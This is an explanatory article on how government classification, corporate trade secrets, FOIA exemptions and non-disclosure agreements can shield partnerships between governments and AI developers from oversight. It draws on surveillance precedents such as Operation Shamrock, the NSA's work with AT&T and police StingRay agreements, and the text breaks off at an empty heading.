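# Secrecy in Partnerships Between Governments and AI Developers

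## What governments and AI companies keep secret, and under what law

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems for defence and intelligence, test them before their release, and sometimes help pay for the computing centres that run them. They work with a few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments classify (formally restrict) information that they judge would harm national security if released. Companies keep trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Both kinds of secrecy can cover the same documents, and according to the theory of mutual shielding, one partner's secrecy then also keeps the other's conduct from outside scrutiny. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so American law governs many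 of these arrangements.

### What each side holds

To judge whether an army uses a model safely, someone would need documents from both the government and the developer. The government holds the contract, including the price and limits on use. It also knows how its staff use the model in practice, which may differ from what the contract describes. It has threat assessments, such as an estimate of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the results of any tests its laboratories run.

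The company holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so there is a strong case for keeping them secret. Training methods would help rivals a great deal, which gives companies a reason to keep those secret too. It is harder to decide how much to disclose of safety evaluations (tests of whether a model will, for example, deceive its users or help with an attack) and incident records. Outsiders need them to check a company's claims, and rivals usually learn little from them, but a report that explains exactly how someone got round a safeguard can help others do the same. Prices are an ordinary business secret, though the case for secrecy is less clear when taxpayers pay them.

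### Classification

In the United States, the rules on classification come mainly from the president. Congress has approved the system only implicitly, through two statutes, according to a guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. President Barack Obama signed the current rules, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009, and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises how agencies apply them.

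Four conditions must hold before an official may classify information. The official must have classification authority, which the president grants and senior officials can delegate in writing. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories. Finally, the official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be "serious," and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave."

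Because of the condition about ownership and control, the order does not cover a safety evaluation that a company runs for itself, but it can cover a report that the same company writes for the Pentagon. If a contractor's employee produces something that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. The categories of information that can be classified are broad, and include weapons, intelligence methods, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Much of what a government learns by testing a frontier model could fit one of the last two.

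The official who classifies information also sets a date for its release, normally within ten years and at most 25, with longer terms for a few subjects such as the identity of human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so even a release after ten years can come too late for any decision the information might have changed.

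The order also forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. The rule is strong on paper, and "organisation" extends it to companies, but it is difficult to enforce. A report on a failed test may both embarrass an agency and reveal a system's weaknesses to an adversary, so an official can truthfully cite the security risk as the reason for classifying it. The order instructs people who hold classified information to challenge improper classification, promises them protection from retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if they do not know it exists.

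Critics have long held that officials classify too much. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, but in September 2026 Lauren Harper still called overclassification "rampant" under both parties in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The government also sometimes fails to protect what it classifies. The website WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents without permission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

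A person can read classified material only if an agency has found them eligible (a decision commonly called a security clearance), they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for their current work.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

A company decides for itself what to protect as a trade secret, without government approval, and guards it with passwords, locked rooms and contracts. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court if someone takes the secret. An older criminal statute forbids federal employees from releasing a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so an official who receives one through a contract has a duty to the company as well as to the government.

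Much of what a company would like to hide has no competitive value and so is not a trade secret. Non-disclosure agreements can cover this information, because the parties can define "confidential information" largely as they please. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does much less for an engineer who has seen a model behave dangerously in a way that no law forbids.

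### One contract through a request for records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Suppose the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) pays an AI company for a model that summarises intelligence reports. The contract describes the work, lists the prices and includes the company's own safety evaluation as an annex. The department's file also contains a memo in which staff argue over whether the model is reliable enough to buy. A researcher requests the full contract and the memo under FOIA.

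The department must first decide whether to admit that the contract exists. If the contract's existence is classified, Executive Order 13526 lets the department refuse to confirm or deny that it has any such records. The researcher can then challenge only that refusal, because the department has not identified any pages to dispute.

If the agency admits that the file exists, reviewers go through it line by line, because the law requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Under Exemption 1, they black out passages showing which intelligence the model processes and for whom. The statute, quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, limits this exemption to information that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that is "in fact properly classified". An agency may classify a document after someone has requested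 it, provided that a senior official takes part and the document is considered individually. It may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification.

Next the department writes to the company, which can object to the release of its information and sue to prevent it. The relevant exemption is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, appeals courts applied a demanding test for "confidential", which the advocacy group Public Citizen explains in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*. They asked whether disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position or impair the government's ability to obtain such information in future.

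The Supreme Court dropped that test in June 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocers received from the federal food-aid programme. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures, and a grocers' trade association appealed. Six justices held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy" (quoted in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately for the other three and would have still required genuine harm to the owner's business (Willamette Law Online, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019).

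Suppose the safety annex in the imagined contract shows that the model invents facts in one summary out of twelve. To withhold that figure under the old test, the department would have had to explain how a rival could use it, and the federal appeals court in Washington had said in 1983 that embarrassing publicity did not count as competitive harm. Now it may be enough that the company keeps such figures private and that the department promised to do the same. An official may not classify the figure to spare the company embarrassment, but Exemption 4 has no matching rule about motive. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that the change could also make some firms more willing to hand over information. That may be a benefit, since a safety annex that nobody outside the department can read is arguably better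 than none.

Agencies may still have to show harm to withhold a record. Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The justices did not apply the amendment because the newspaper's request was older. Some lower courts have since asked agencies to show harm under Exemption 4, though they disagree about what kind. The exemption also does not easily cover the results of tests that the government runs itself, since the government did not obtain those results "from a person".

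The memo falls under Exemption 5, which protects communications within and between agencies that the government could also withhold in a lawsuit, including legal advice and frank discussion before a decision. The exemption does not cover the signed contract, because the contract is a decision, but it does cover the staff's doubts about the model's reliability. Reviewers may release little of the memo except the facts they can separate from the argument.

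So the researcher gets the standard clauses, perhaps the total price, and many redactions, and can appeal within the department and then sue. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the pages in private, and the department must justify each deletion. But judges usually accept an official's sworn explanation for withholding classified passages. *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, from CBS News, describes a 2026 Pentagon legislative proposal that would also let the secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", sensitive material that does not meet the standard for classification.

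### Who can look inside

A deletion hides a passage from the researcher and from everyone else who relies on FOIA. Other people have routes of their own.

| Overseer | What it can reach | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Records and testimony from agencies and companies; secret briefings | A majority willing to issue subpoenas; cleared staff |
| Courts | Evidence in a particular case, including papers a judge reads alone | A party entitled to sue, and a government that does not successfully claim that state secrets bar the evidence |
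| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies | Their own agency's files; contractors' documents by subpoena | Clearances, staff and independence from the agency's head |
| Auditors | Agency and contract records for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress; company files for private firms | Legal rights of access for the GAO; the company's agreement for private firms |
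| The press | Whatever FOIA, documents and sources yield | People willing to talk, and money for lawsuits |
| Outside researchers | Published reports and models they can use | Access to the model, often on terms the developer sets |

Several of these routes narrowed in 2025 and 2026. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that do not comply could lose their contracts and future federal work, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House says that members of Congress have been harassing private companies to obtain confidential presidential communications. Presidents of both parties have claimed this privilege, but it is far from absolute.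 *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) says that a subpoenaed contractor must choose between defying the order, which puts the survival of its business at risk now, and defying Congress, which risks contempt proceedings later.

Inspectors general are weaker than they were. Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025 (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*), and *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) puts the total dismissed since then at nearly 20. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) found that the average office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 and that inspectors general are producing fewer reports. Regardless of staffing, the defense secretary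 may stop the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries into sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

The GAO may soon be led by an official from the administration it audits. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reported on 1 December that a Senate committee had advanced the nomination of Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland had promised to oversee the administration, telling senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*). The press depends on insiders, and a news item published with Heckman and Newhouse's article describes a plan to have federal employees across the government sign a non-disclosure agreement. Two House Democrats have introduced a bill that would in effect block the plan.

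### Publicity without oversight, and oversight without publicity

Public disclosure lets anyone read a document, whereas oversight lets someone other than the people responsible examine what they did, ask for more information and possibly make them change it. If a company publishes a long safety report but lets nobody outside see the underlying tests, outsiders cannot tell what the report leaves out. The reverse is common in intelligence work, where members of a congressional committee are briefed on a programme behind closed doors, question the officials who run it and may cut its budget, while the programme stays secret from the public.

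Overseers with access to secret material can protect a real secret and still catch a mistake. But the public has to trust them, and they may be too busy, too friendly with the agency or too short of technical staff to notice that a model is failing. If they do notice, the rules that give them access also restrict what they can say. Members of Congress have one way around these restrictions, because the Constitution protects what they say in the course of legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

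## The argument that each side's secrecy protects the other

An official who classifies a report may be protecting a real secret, and so may a company that marks the same report confidential. Mutual shielding can happen even if both act in good faith. The argument has five premises:

1. When an agency buys or tests a company's AI system, each partner holds records that outsiders would need to judge the other's conduct.
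2. Each partner has its own legal grounds for withholding those records, and motives for secrecy that the law does not recognise, such as avoiding embarrassment.
3. Either partner can often keep a record secret even if the other would release it.
4. So a record that would expose one partner's mistakes may stay secret on the other partner's legal grounds.
5. Both partners understand this, so each has less to fear from its own mistakes and a reason to defend the other's secrecy.

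If all five claims hold, outsiders learn less about a joint project than they would if either partner ran it alone. The claim that either partner can block release is true of only some routes to disclosure, and much of the disagreement among scholars is about this claim. The claim about what the partners understand is the hardest to prove because it concerns motives, but the argument does not need it, since the public learns just as little if nobody planned the result.

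### What each partner gains and loses

A company that does classified work is harder to sue. The main reason is the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets the government keep evidence out of court if its disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court formally recognised the privilege in 1953, after a B-29 bomber crashed and the Air Force refused to give the accident report to the widows who were suing. Without the report, they could not make a case for negligence, according to Laura Donohue's *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2010). Someone injured by a military AI system could face the same difficulty in suing its developer.

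Classification also hides the work from most of the company's own staff, so they cannot protest against it. Ashley Deeks noted in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that some companies with classified contracts had begun to object to what the government was doing, partly because their employees demanded it. When a commercial product fails, customers complain and journalists hear of it, but if a model fails on a classified network, the officials who chose it may be the only people who know.

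The agency gains Exemption 4, in addition to Exemption 1, as a ground for refusing records requests. LPE Project's *Public Money, Private Secrets* argues that since the *Argus Leader* ruling, an agency and its private partner can make information confidential simply by agreeing that it is, though courts can still limit what counts as commercial.

An agency can also distance itself from its duties under public law. FOIA binds agencies but not companies, and no general law requires technology companies to disclose what they do. A review from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes an example from a book by the journalist Byron Tau. Babel Street sold a phone-location tracking tool, Locate X, under contracts that barred anyone from mentioning its data in court records or introducing it as evidence. A judge cannot rule on whether a surveillance method is lawful if nobody tells the court about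 it, and an agency that signs such a contract can say that the contract requires its silence.

This secrecy harms both partners, because each may lack information it needs from the other. An agency that cannot see how a company trained its model has to take the company's word for how reliable the model is. If the model fails on a classified network, the company may never find out and so be unable to fix it.

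The government can also use classification against a company in court. In 1988 two defence contractors, General Dynamics and a company that later became part of Boeing, agreed to develop a stealth aircraft for the Navy, the A-12 Avenger. The government later held them in default. They replied that they had relied on the government to give them classified technical information (Donohue, 2011, *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case*). The government invoked state secrets, so the court could not try that defence. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan observed that heads or tails, the government wins. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the suit began, according to FindLaw's case summary, so neither could use the courts to recover money from the other. The government's control over when to invoke secrecy is a risk for a developer that counts on classification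 for protection.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency and a company both hold a report on a failed test. The agency would release it with probability 0.6 and the company with probability 0.5, and neither decision affects the other. If both must agree, the report comes out with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If either can release it alone, the report stays secret only when both refuse, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it comes out with probability 0.8.

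If the state had held the report alone, the chance of release would have been 0.6. Adding a partner therefore halves that chance if the partner can block release, and raises it by a third if the partner can publish without permission.

FOIA resembles the rule that both sides must agree to disclosure, because a requester has to get past both exemptions. It differs in that a company can object to release but cannot veto it.

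A leak has the same effect as the rule that either partner can release information, since it takes only one person on either side. A quarrel can too, because each partner may want to publish whatever makes the other look bad. The law also limits what comes out this way, since a company that has fallen out with an agency still can't legally publish classified information, though it can discuss the contract's unclassified terms and its own conduct. Congress can also subpoena either partner, though President Trump's November 2026 order to contractors brings that route closer to requiring the cooperation of both.

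The example's least realistic assumption is that the partners act independently, because both react to the same facts. A routine report worries neither of them, but a report of a serious failure embarrasses both the agency that chose the model and the company that built it. Suppose that half of all reports are routine and half are embarrassing, and that the partners release them with the made-up probabilities below. On average, the state still releases 60% of its reports and the company 50%.

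| Report | State would release | Company would release | Comes out if both must agree | Comes out if either can release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Embarrassing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

When both must agree, a larger share of reports is released than in the simple version (0.39 against 0.3), but about 92% of those released are routine. The partner's power to block cuts an embarrassing report's chance of release from 0.3 to 0.06. Anyone who judged the partnership by the number of reports released would think it fairly open, even though it rarely releases the ones that matter most to an overseer.

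If the state and the company instead had opposed interests, and disagreed as often as the original figures of 0.6 and 0.5 allow, at least one of them would always be willing to release the report, and both would be willing only a tenth of the time. Secrecy would then depend almost entirely on whether the willing partner was free to release it alone. A confidentiality clause signed before anyone knows what the tests will show removes that freedom.

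### Handshakes and lawsuits

Most of the evidence for the argument comes from surveillance, where agencies wanted data that communications companies held. In *All the President's Spies* (2008), the legal scholar Jon Michaels examined intelligence partnerships based on informal agreements instead of court orders. A *Harvard Law Review* chapter, *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), draws on Michaels for the history of Western Union, the telegraph company. During the Second World War, Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables under an arrangement known as Operation Shamrock. The company continued for another thirty years after the war without any legal basis, until a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, exposed the arrangement in 1976. Western Union resumed informal cooperation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

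To get a court order, an agency has to put its request to a judge, and the company can contest the order. If an executive agrees to help informally, no judge sees the request, and there may be few written records for anyone to ask for later. Both partners may also have broken the law, in which case neither can expose the other without exposing itself.

AT&T's work with the National Security Agency (NSA) followed the same pattern. The company began helping the agency within days of the start of a surveillance programme in October 2001, and an AT&T engineer later described a company room that seemed to be used to copy internet traffic for the NSA. The programme had no clear legal basis until 2008, when Congress authorised it and gave participating companies full immunity for their past involvement. Refusing may have been costly, since another telecommunications company said it lost government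 contracts after turning the NSA down over legal concerns.

These cases fit the argument well, including its premise about motives. They also show that both outsiders and insiders can break the arrangement. A Senate committee ended Operation Shamrock, though only after three decades, and an employee revealed AT&T's role.

Donohue studied how the state secrets privilege is used in lawsuits. Earlier writers had mostly studied published rulings, which leave out cases that the parties dropped or judges decided on other grounds. Donohue also searched court dockets and found that the government had invoked the privilege in more than 100 cases between January 2001 and January 2009, over five times as many as scholars had been discussing. In scores of other cases, private companies raised the privilege themselves, expecting the government to step in and support them. Donohue lists disputes over contracts,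 patents, fraud, dismissals and wrongful death, and more than fifty suits about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping.

She also suggests that a new form of "greymail" was emerging. Greymail usually means a defendant's threat to reveal secrets at trial so that prosecutors will drop the case. In the new form, a company deeply involved in government work might threaten to release damaging information unless the government supported its claim to secrecy. That would complicate the worked example, because a partner that can publish can also offer its silence in exchange for protection, and the record then stays secret even though either side could have released it.

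The count does not show how many of the secrets were genuine or how often a company's claim succeeded. Judges also do not always defer to the government. Crater, a firm, accused the telecommunications company Lucent of misusing its trade secrets for an underwater coupling device, and the government invoked state secrets because some of the work was secret. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that this did not automatically end the claim, as Mondaq's *State Secrets Privilege Does Not Necessarily Preclude Inquiry* reports.

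In 2009, after most of Donohue's cases had begun, Attorney General Eric Holder tightened the procedure by requiring a review committee to examine each proposed use of the privilege and the attorney general to approve it personally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2011), the Justice Department also said it would not defend a claim made to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The policy addresses the government's motives for claiming the privilege, but it does not help a plaintiff whose evidence against a company is part of a genuine secret.

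### Opaque machines and secretive companies

The best-known account of how AI changes national security secrecy is a 2025 book by Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, which describes a "double black box". The first box is the secrecy of national security decisions, which Congress and the courts already struggle to see into, and the second is the AI system itself. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay based on the book, Deeks explains that users and even programmers generally cannot tell how such a system reached a recommendation. An official may therefore be unable to justify a decision even to a colleague with every clearance.

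The opacity of a model is easy to confuse with mutual shielding, but it is a different problem from the secrecy of the company that made the model. Even if a developer published its weights, training data and contracts, nobody could yet tell from them why the model picked out one vehicle in a drone video and ignored another. A company can also keep secret a program that would be easy to understand. Better disclosure rules would help only with corporate secrecy, and better tools for interpreting models only with opacity. An overseer of military AI may face both problems in addition to classification.

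Deeks says that companies' involvement "exacerbate[s]" the problem. Companies may be careless or untruthful about training data, misrepresent how well their systems work, or "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". Faiza Patel quotes these passages in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Patel adds, in summarising Deeks's book, that government lawyers will have trouble tracing the data behind an algorithm, and more trouble if a contractor trained it.

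The company's secrecy can keep information from the state as well as from the public, which weakens every overseer who depends on a government agency for information. A congressional committee can demand everything the Pentagon knows about a model and still learn nothing about how the developer trained it, because the developer never told the Pentagon. The committee would have to ask the company, and might not know what to ask for.

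### Companies as a check on the state

Other scholars have argued that a private partner can make the state easier to oversee. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein disputed the view that a few giant technology companies make surveillance easier. After the 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to disable security features on an attacker's iPhone. Apple did not deny that it could technically comply, but it refused and fought the order in court for months. Rozenshtein expected more such resistance. In his account, companies resist by insisting on legal procedure, going to court, designing products that they cannot unlock themselves, and lobbying. Their resistance also gives judges and legislators a view of more of what the government does.

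In the case that bears most directly on mutual shielding, a company went to court to loosen secrecy that the government had imposed on it. Microsoft sued in 2016, saying that the government routinely attached secrecy orders to its demands for customers' data, often with no end date, which kept the company from telling those customers. The public had no way of knowing how common these orders were until Microsoft complained. In October 2017 the Justice Department issued new limits on the orders, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

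Deeks was fairly hopeful about companies in 2020. She pointed out that they lose money if they act on bad intelligence, fear being associated with illegal programmes, and have leverage because the government needs what they know. They can sometimes alert Congress without revealing anything classified. Representative Adam Schiff, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said he first heard of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference. But Deeks also listed reasons for companies to keep quiet. The government may give friendly firms earlier warnings of threats, and company officials who used to work in intelligence may trust their old colleagues too much.

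Companies also tend to resist when it suits them. In January 2006, days before launching a censored search engine in China, Google refused a US government demand for data on its users' searches. Many commentators suspected it was trying to protect its reputation. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had handed over similar data without objecting. Rozenshtein himself warned that companies might use their opposition to surveillance to win trust "that may ultimately prove unearned". Bloch-Wehba (2023) describes policing as a lasting influence on the rules and technical systems that platforms such as Facebook use to govern their users. If so, the company and the state may grow more alike over time, leaving the company with fewer reasons to object.

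Patel, who helps direct the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, doubts that AI companies will restrain security agencies. The companies have pushed hard for the government to adopt AI as a matter of national security, and they often warn that regulation would hold back innovation. Deeks said at a panel in September 2025 that she too had become more pessimistic about technology companies as a check, and that they seemed less interested in ethics than when she began her book, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. As of March 2026 she still counted them among the outsiders who "can sometimes see behind a curtain of secrecy", but described none of these outsiders as a complete answer, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026).

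Much depends on who the customer is. Apple's customers did not want the FBI reading their phones, so resisting the FBI was good for business. When the Pentagon is the customer, the people its decisions affect may have no dealings with the developer, which favours Patel's argument. But the leading developers also sell to the public and compete for engineers, many of whom care how the military uses their work. Rozenshtein's mechanism should still work where those customers and engineers can find out what the company has agreed to, and it should be weakest for work that is classified from the start.

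### What would count as evidence

Researchers cannot study secrecy that fully succeeds, so nearly all the known cases are ones in which something became public. These cases can show how one side's secrecy shields the other and how that shielding fails, but not how common the shielding is.

A refusal to disclose information supports the argument if it is based on one partner's reasons for secrecy but protects the other partner's conduct. For example, an agency might cite a company's commercial interests to withhold a test report, and a later leak might show that the embarrassing passages concerned the agency's own decisions. A company might invoke state secrets in an ordinary contract dispute before any official had expressed concern. If an overseer with full clearance still could not see a developer's safety tests, that would be especially strong evidence, because the clearance removes the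 security reason for refusing.

A partner's disclosure against its own interests is evidence against the argument. For example, a company might risk a contract by publicly objecting to its terms, or an agency might publish poor results for a model it has bought. A court that makes both partners produce their records also weakens the argument. Proof that the withheld information was dangerous would show that the secrecy was justified, but this is less decisive because justified secrecy can still hide someone else's mistake.

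The fairest test would compare joint projects with similar ones that a single party controls, such as a model that an agency built in its own laboratory. If requesters, judges and committees learned about as much from both, the second partner's secrecy would add no protection.

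## Police phone trackers and the confidentiality agreements behind them

Cell-site simulators are an unusually well-documented case of a company and a government agency both demanding silence about the same product, though the devices contain no modern AI. Police often call the device a StingRay, after a model from Harris Corporation, a Florida electronics firm. It imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones look for the strongest signal nearby, so those within range connect to it and send their identifying numbers. An officer enters the identifying number of a suspect's phone, obtained from the phone company, and the device shows the direction and strength of that phone's signal. The officer can then drive or walk towards the signal and follow the phone to a particular apartment. The simulator also collects the numbers of bystanders' phones and may briefly interrupt their service.

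### Two promises of silence

A police force that bought from Harris usually made separate confidentiality promises to the company and the FBI. Tucson, Arizona, agreed not to "discuss, publish, release or disclose any information" about Harris's products without its written consent, according to Associated Press' *US police phone-tracking accords often kept secret* (2014). The Durango Herald reported that the city also had to tell Harris about public-records requests so that the company could fight them in court. When a journalist asked for records, the Tucson police blacked out passages at Harris's request. A legal complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Arizona says the police cited Exemption 4 of the federal FOIA but gave no reason under Arizona law. An agreement that a Delaware state police detective signed with Harris in 2010 barred police from telling even legislators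 about the technology, according to Techdirt's *Harris Stingray Nondisclosure Agreement Forbids Cops From Telling Legislators About Surveillance Tech* (2018).

The simulators transmit radio signals, so Harris needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell them. The approval required state and local police to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI before they could get one. Harris told the FBI which agencies wanted to buy one, and the FBI sent them a letter to sign.

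The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, received its letter from the FBI in June 2012. The FBI's *Acquisition of Wireless Collection Equipment/Technology and Non-Disclosure Obligations* (2012) justifies secrecy on the grounds that suspects who knew about the device might "employ countermeasures to avoid detection", which would endanger officers and make the technology "essentially useless". The office could use evidence from the device, but without the FBI's written approval it could not give any other information about the equipment in warrant applications, testimony or appeals, or even in response to a court order. If the FBI asked, the office had to "seek dismissal of the case in lieu of using or providing" information that might compromise the device. It also had to tell the FBI about requests from legislators, and it accepted sole liability for any unlawful use.

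These terms show how either partner can often keep a record secret even if the other would release it. A sheriff who wanted to explain the device to a judge needed the FBI's permission, and sometimes the manufacturer's too. *Law Enforcement Use of Cell-Site Simulation Technologies* (2016), a staff report from the House Oversight Committee's 2015 and 2016 investigation of the devices, describes one manufacturer whose terms of sale also barred buyers from discussing the equipment in court without its written consent.

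The agreements mostly hid police conduct, but they also made Harris's statements harder to check. Harris had told the FCC that police used the device only in emergencies, according to the Daily Herald's *Police secretive about use of phone monitoring devices*. Police in Tallahassee, Florida, used a simulator in about 250 investigations between 2007 and early 2014. The FCC could hardly have learned this from public records while the agreements barred police from disclosing it.

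### Cases dropped and pleaded down

One of those investigations concerned Tadrae McKenzie, who, with two friends, had used BB guns to rob a small-time dealer of $130 worth of marijuana. McKenzie faced at least four years in prison. A technical expert for the defence mapped the location data police had obtained from Verizon and found it too imprecise to have led them to one house. Under questioning, an officer admitted using a simulator but would not explain how it worked, citing the agreement with the FBI. A judge then ordered the police to show the device to the defence. Two days before the deadline, prosecutors offered a plea bargain, and McKenzie received six months' probation.

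In April 2015, St. Louis prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three robbery suspects, one day before defence lawyers were to question an officer about a cell-site simulator. Associated Press (2015) reported that a spokeswoman for the prosecutors denied any connection and that the court papers cited evidence weakening the case. A public defender was convinced that the charges were dropped because of the planned questioning. One victim, who needed 18 stitches after the robbers pistol-whipped him, was told only that "legal issues" had come up.

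A Baltimore detective testified that same month that the FBI had told prosecutors to drop cases if courts pressed too hard for details about the device, according to Reuters' *Baltimore police used secret cell phone surveillance tech* (2015). In May the FBI said that it had never invoked the dismissal clause, which it called a "last resort", and that police were free to say they had used the equipment. HeraldNet's *FBI clarifies rules on cellphone-tracking devices* (2015) quotes a defence lawyer who called this "a little disingenuous", since officers had signed a promise not to disclose anything about the technology at trial.

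The FBI's statement and the detective's testimony may both be true. A prosecutor who has read the clause can settle a case early, so the FBI never has to ask. But the police had good reason to read the agreement more strictly than the FBI later did, because the letter describes even the existence of such equipment as sensitive.

### The courts and the agreements

The Erie County letter became public because the New York Civil Liberties Union asked for it. In July 2014 the sheriff's office denied the group's entire records request, citing eight reasons, including trade secrets. The group sued in November. By January 2015 the office had released some documents with deletions, including most of the FBI letter, and had dropped its trade secrets claim. It now argued that the records would expose police methods, that they were internal communications, and that federal export controls on military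 technology barred their release.

Patrick NeMoyer, a state trial judge, read the originals in private and rejected nearly all of this in March 2015. In *Matter of New York Civ. Liberties Union v Erie County Sheriff's Off* (2015), he found that the letter contained little about how the device worked and consisted mainly of instructions to staff to conceal it. New York law makes public any "instructions to staff that affect the public", and he thought an instruction to abandon a prosecution plainly qualified. The FBI also could not create an exemption to New York's records law by contract, since only a statute can do that. The ruling also released 47 reports on the device's use between 2010 and 2014. At least four concerned missing or possibly suicidal people, a use few would object to. Only the most recent report mentioned a court order.

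In January 2016 an Arizona appeals court reversed at least part of a trial court's decision for Tucson. It held that the city's police had broken the state's records law by failing to release files promptly, according to the ACLU of Arizona. But in 2019 the *Argus Leader* decision moved federal law towards secrecy for business information.

The most thorough judicial criticism of the agreements came in the case of Kerron Andrews, whom a witness had identified as the person who shot three people during a drug deal. In May 2014 Baltimore police trying to find him obtained a pen register order, which allows police to record the numbers a phone dials and requires less evidence than a search warrant. The application mentioned a "Cellular Tracking Device" without explaining what it did. The phone company's data located Andrews's phone only to within 200 to 1,600 metres, so a detective used a newer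 Harris model, the Hailstorm, to trace it to one apartment. Officers arrested Andrews there and found a gun in the couch.

The defence asked how the police had found the apartment. In January 2015 prosecutors replied that they did not have that information. One of them first told the defence about the simulator in May. The trial judge then barred the gun from evidence, and an appeals court upheld the decision in March 2016.

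The US Constitution requires searches to be reasonable, and a judge cannot assess that without knowing how the police will carry out a search and what it may reveal. Judge Leahy, writing for the appeals court in *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews* (2016), concluded that an agreement withholding those details "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal". It appeared to the court that the police had sought the weaker order instead of a warrant because of the agreement. The court ruled that police need a warrant, or an equivalent order, to use a simulator unless an established exception applies, so the state lost evidence in its attempted murder case.

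That penalty did not last in every case. In 2017 Maryland's highest court voted four to three to allow evidence from another simulator search. Judge McDonald wrote in *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr.* that the evidence was allowed because the officers had reasonably relied on the order they had.

### Federal devices and the warrant policy

The House Oversight Committee found that the Justice Department had 310 cell-site simulators and spent more than $71 million on the technology in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, while the Department of Homeland Security had 124 and spent more than $24 million. Each device cost between $41,500 and $500,000. Homeland Security identified $1.8 million in grants that state and local police had spent on simulators, but it did not track this spending separately, so the true total may be higher.

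When the committee began its investigation in April 2015, federal agencies often used simulators under orders that required less evidence than a warrant. On 3 September, with a public hearing approaching, the Justice Department announced that its agents would need a warrant except in emergencies and a few other exceptional circumstances. The policy also applies when its agents help local police. Agents applying to use a simulator must tell the judge how the technique works and that it may disrupt other people's phones. When tracking a known phone, they must delete all the data as soon as they locate the phone, and at least once a day.

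But the policy is an internal rule that defendants have no right to enforce, and it does not mention the FBI's non-disclosure agreements.

### How the facts came out

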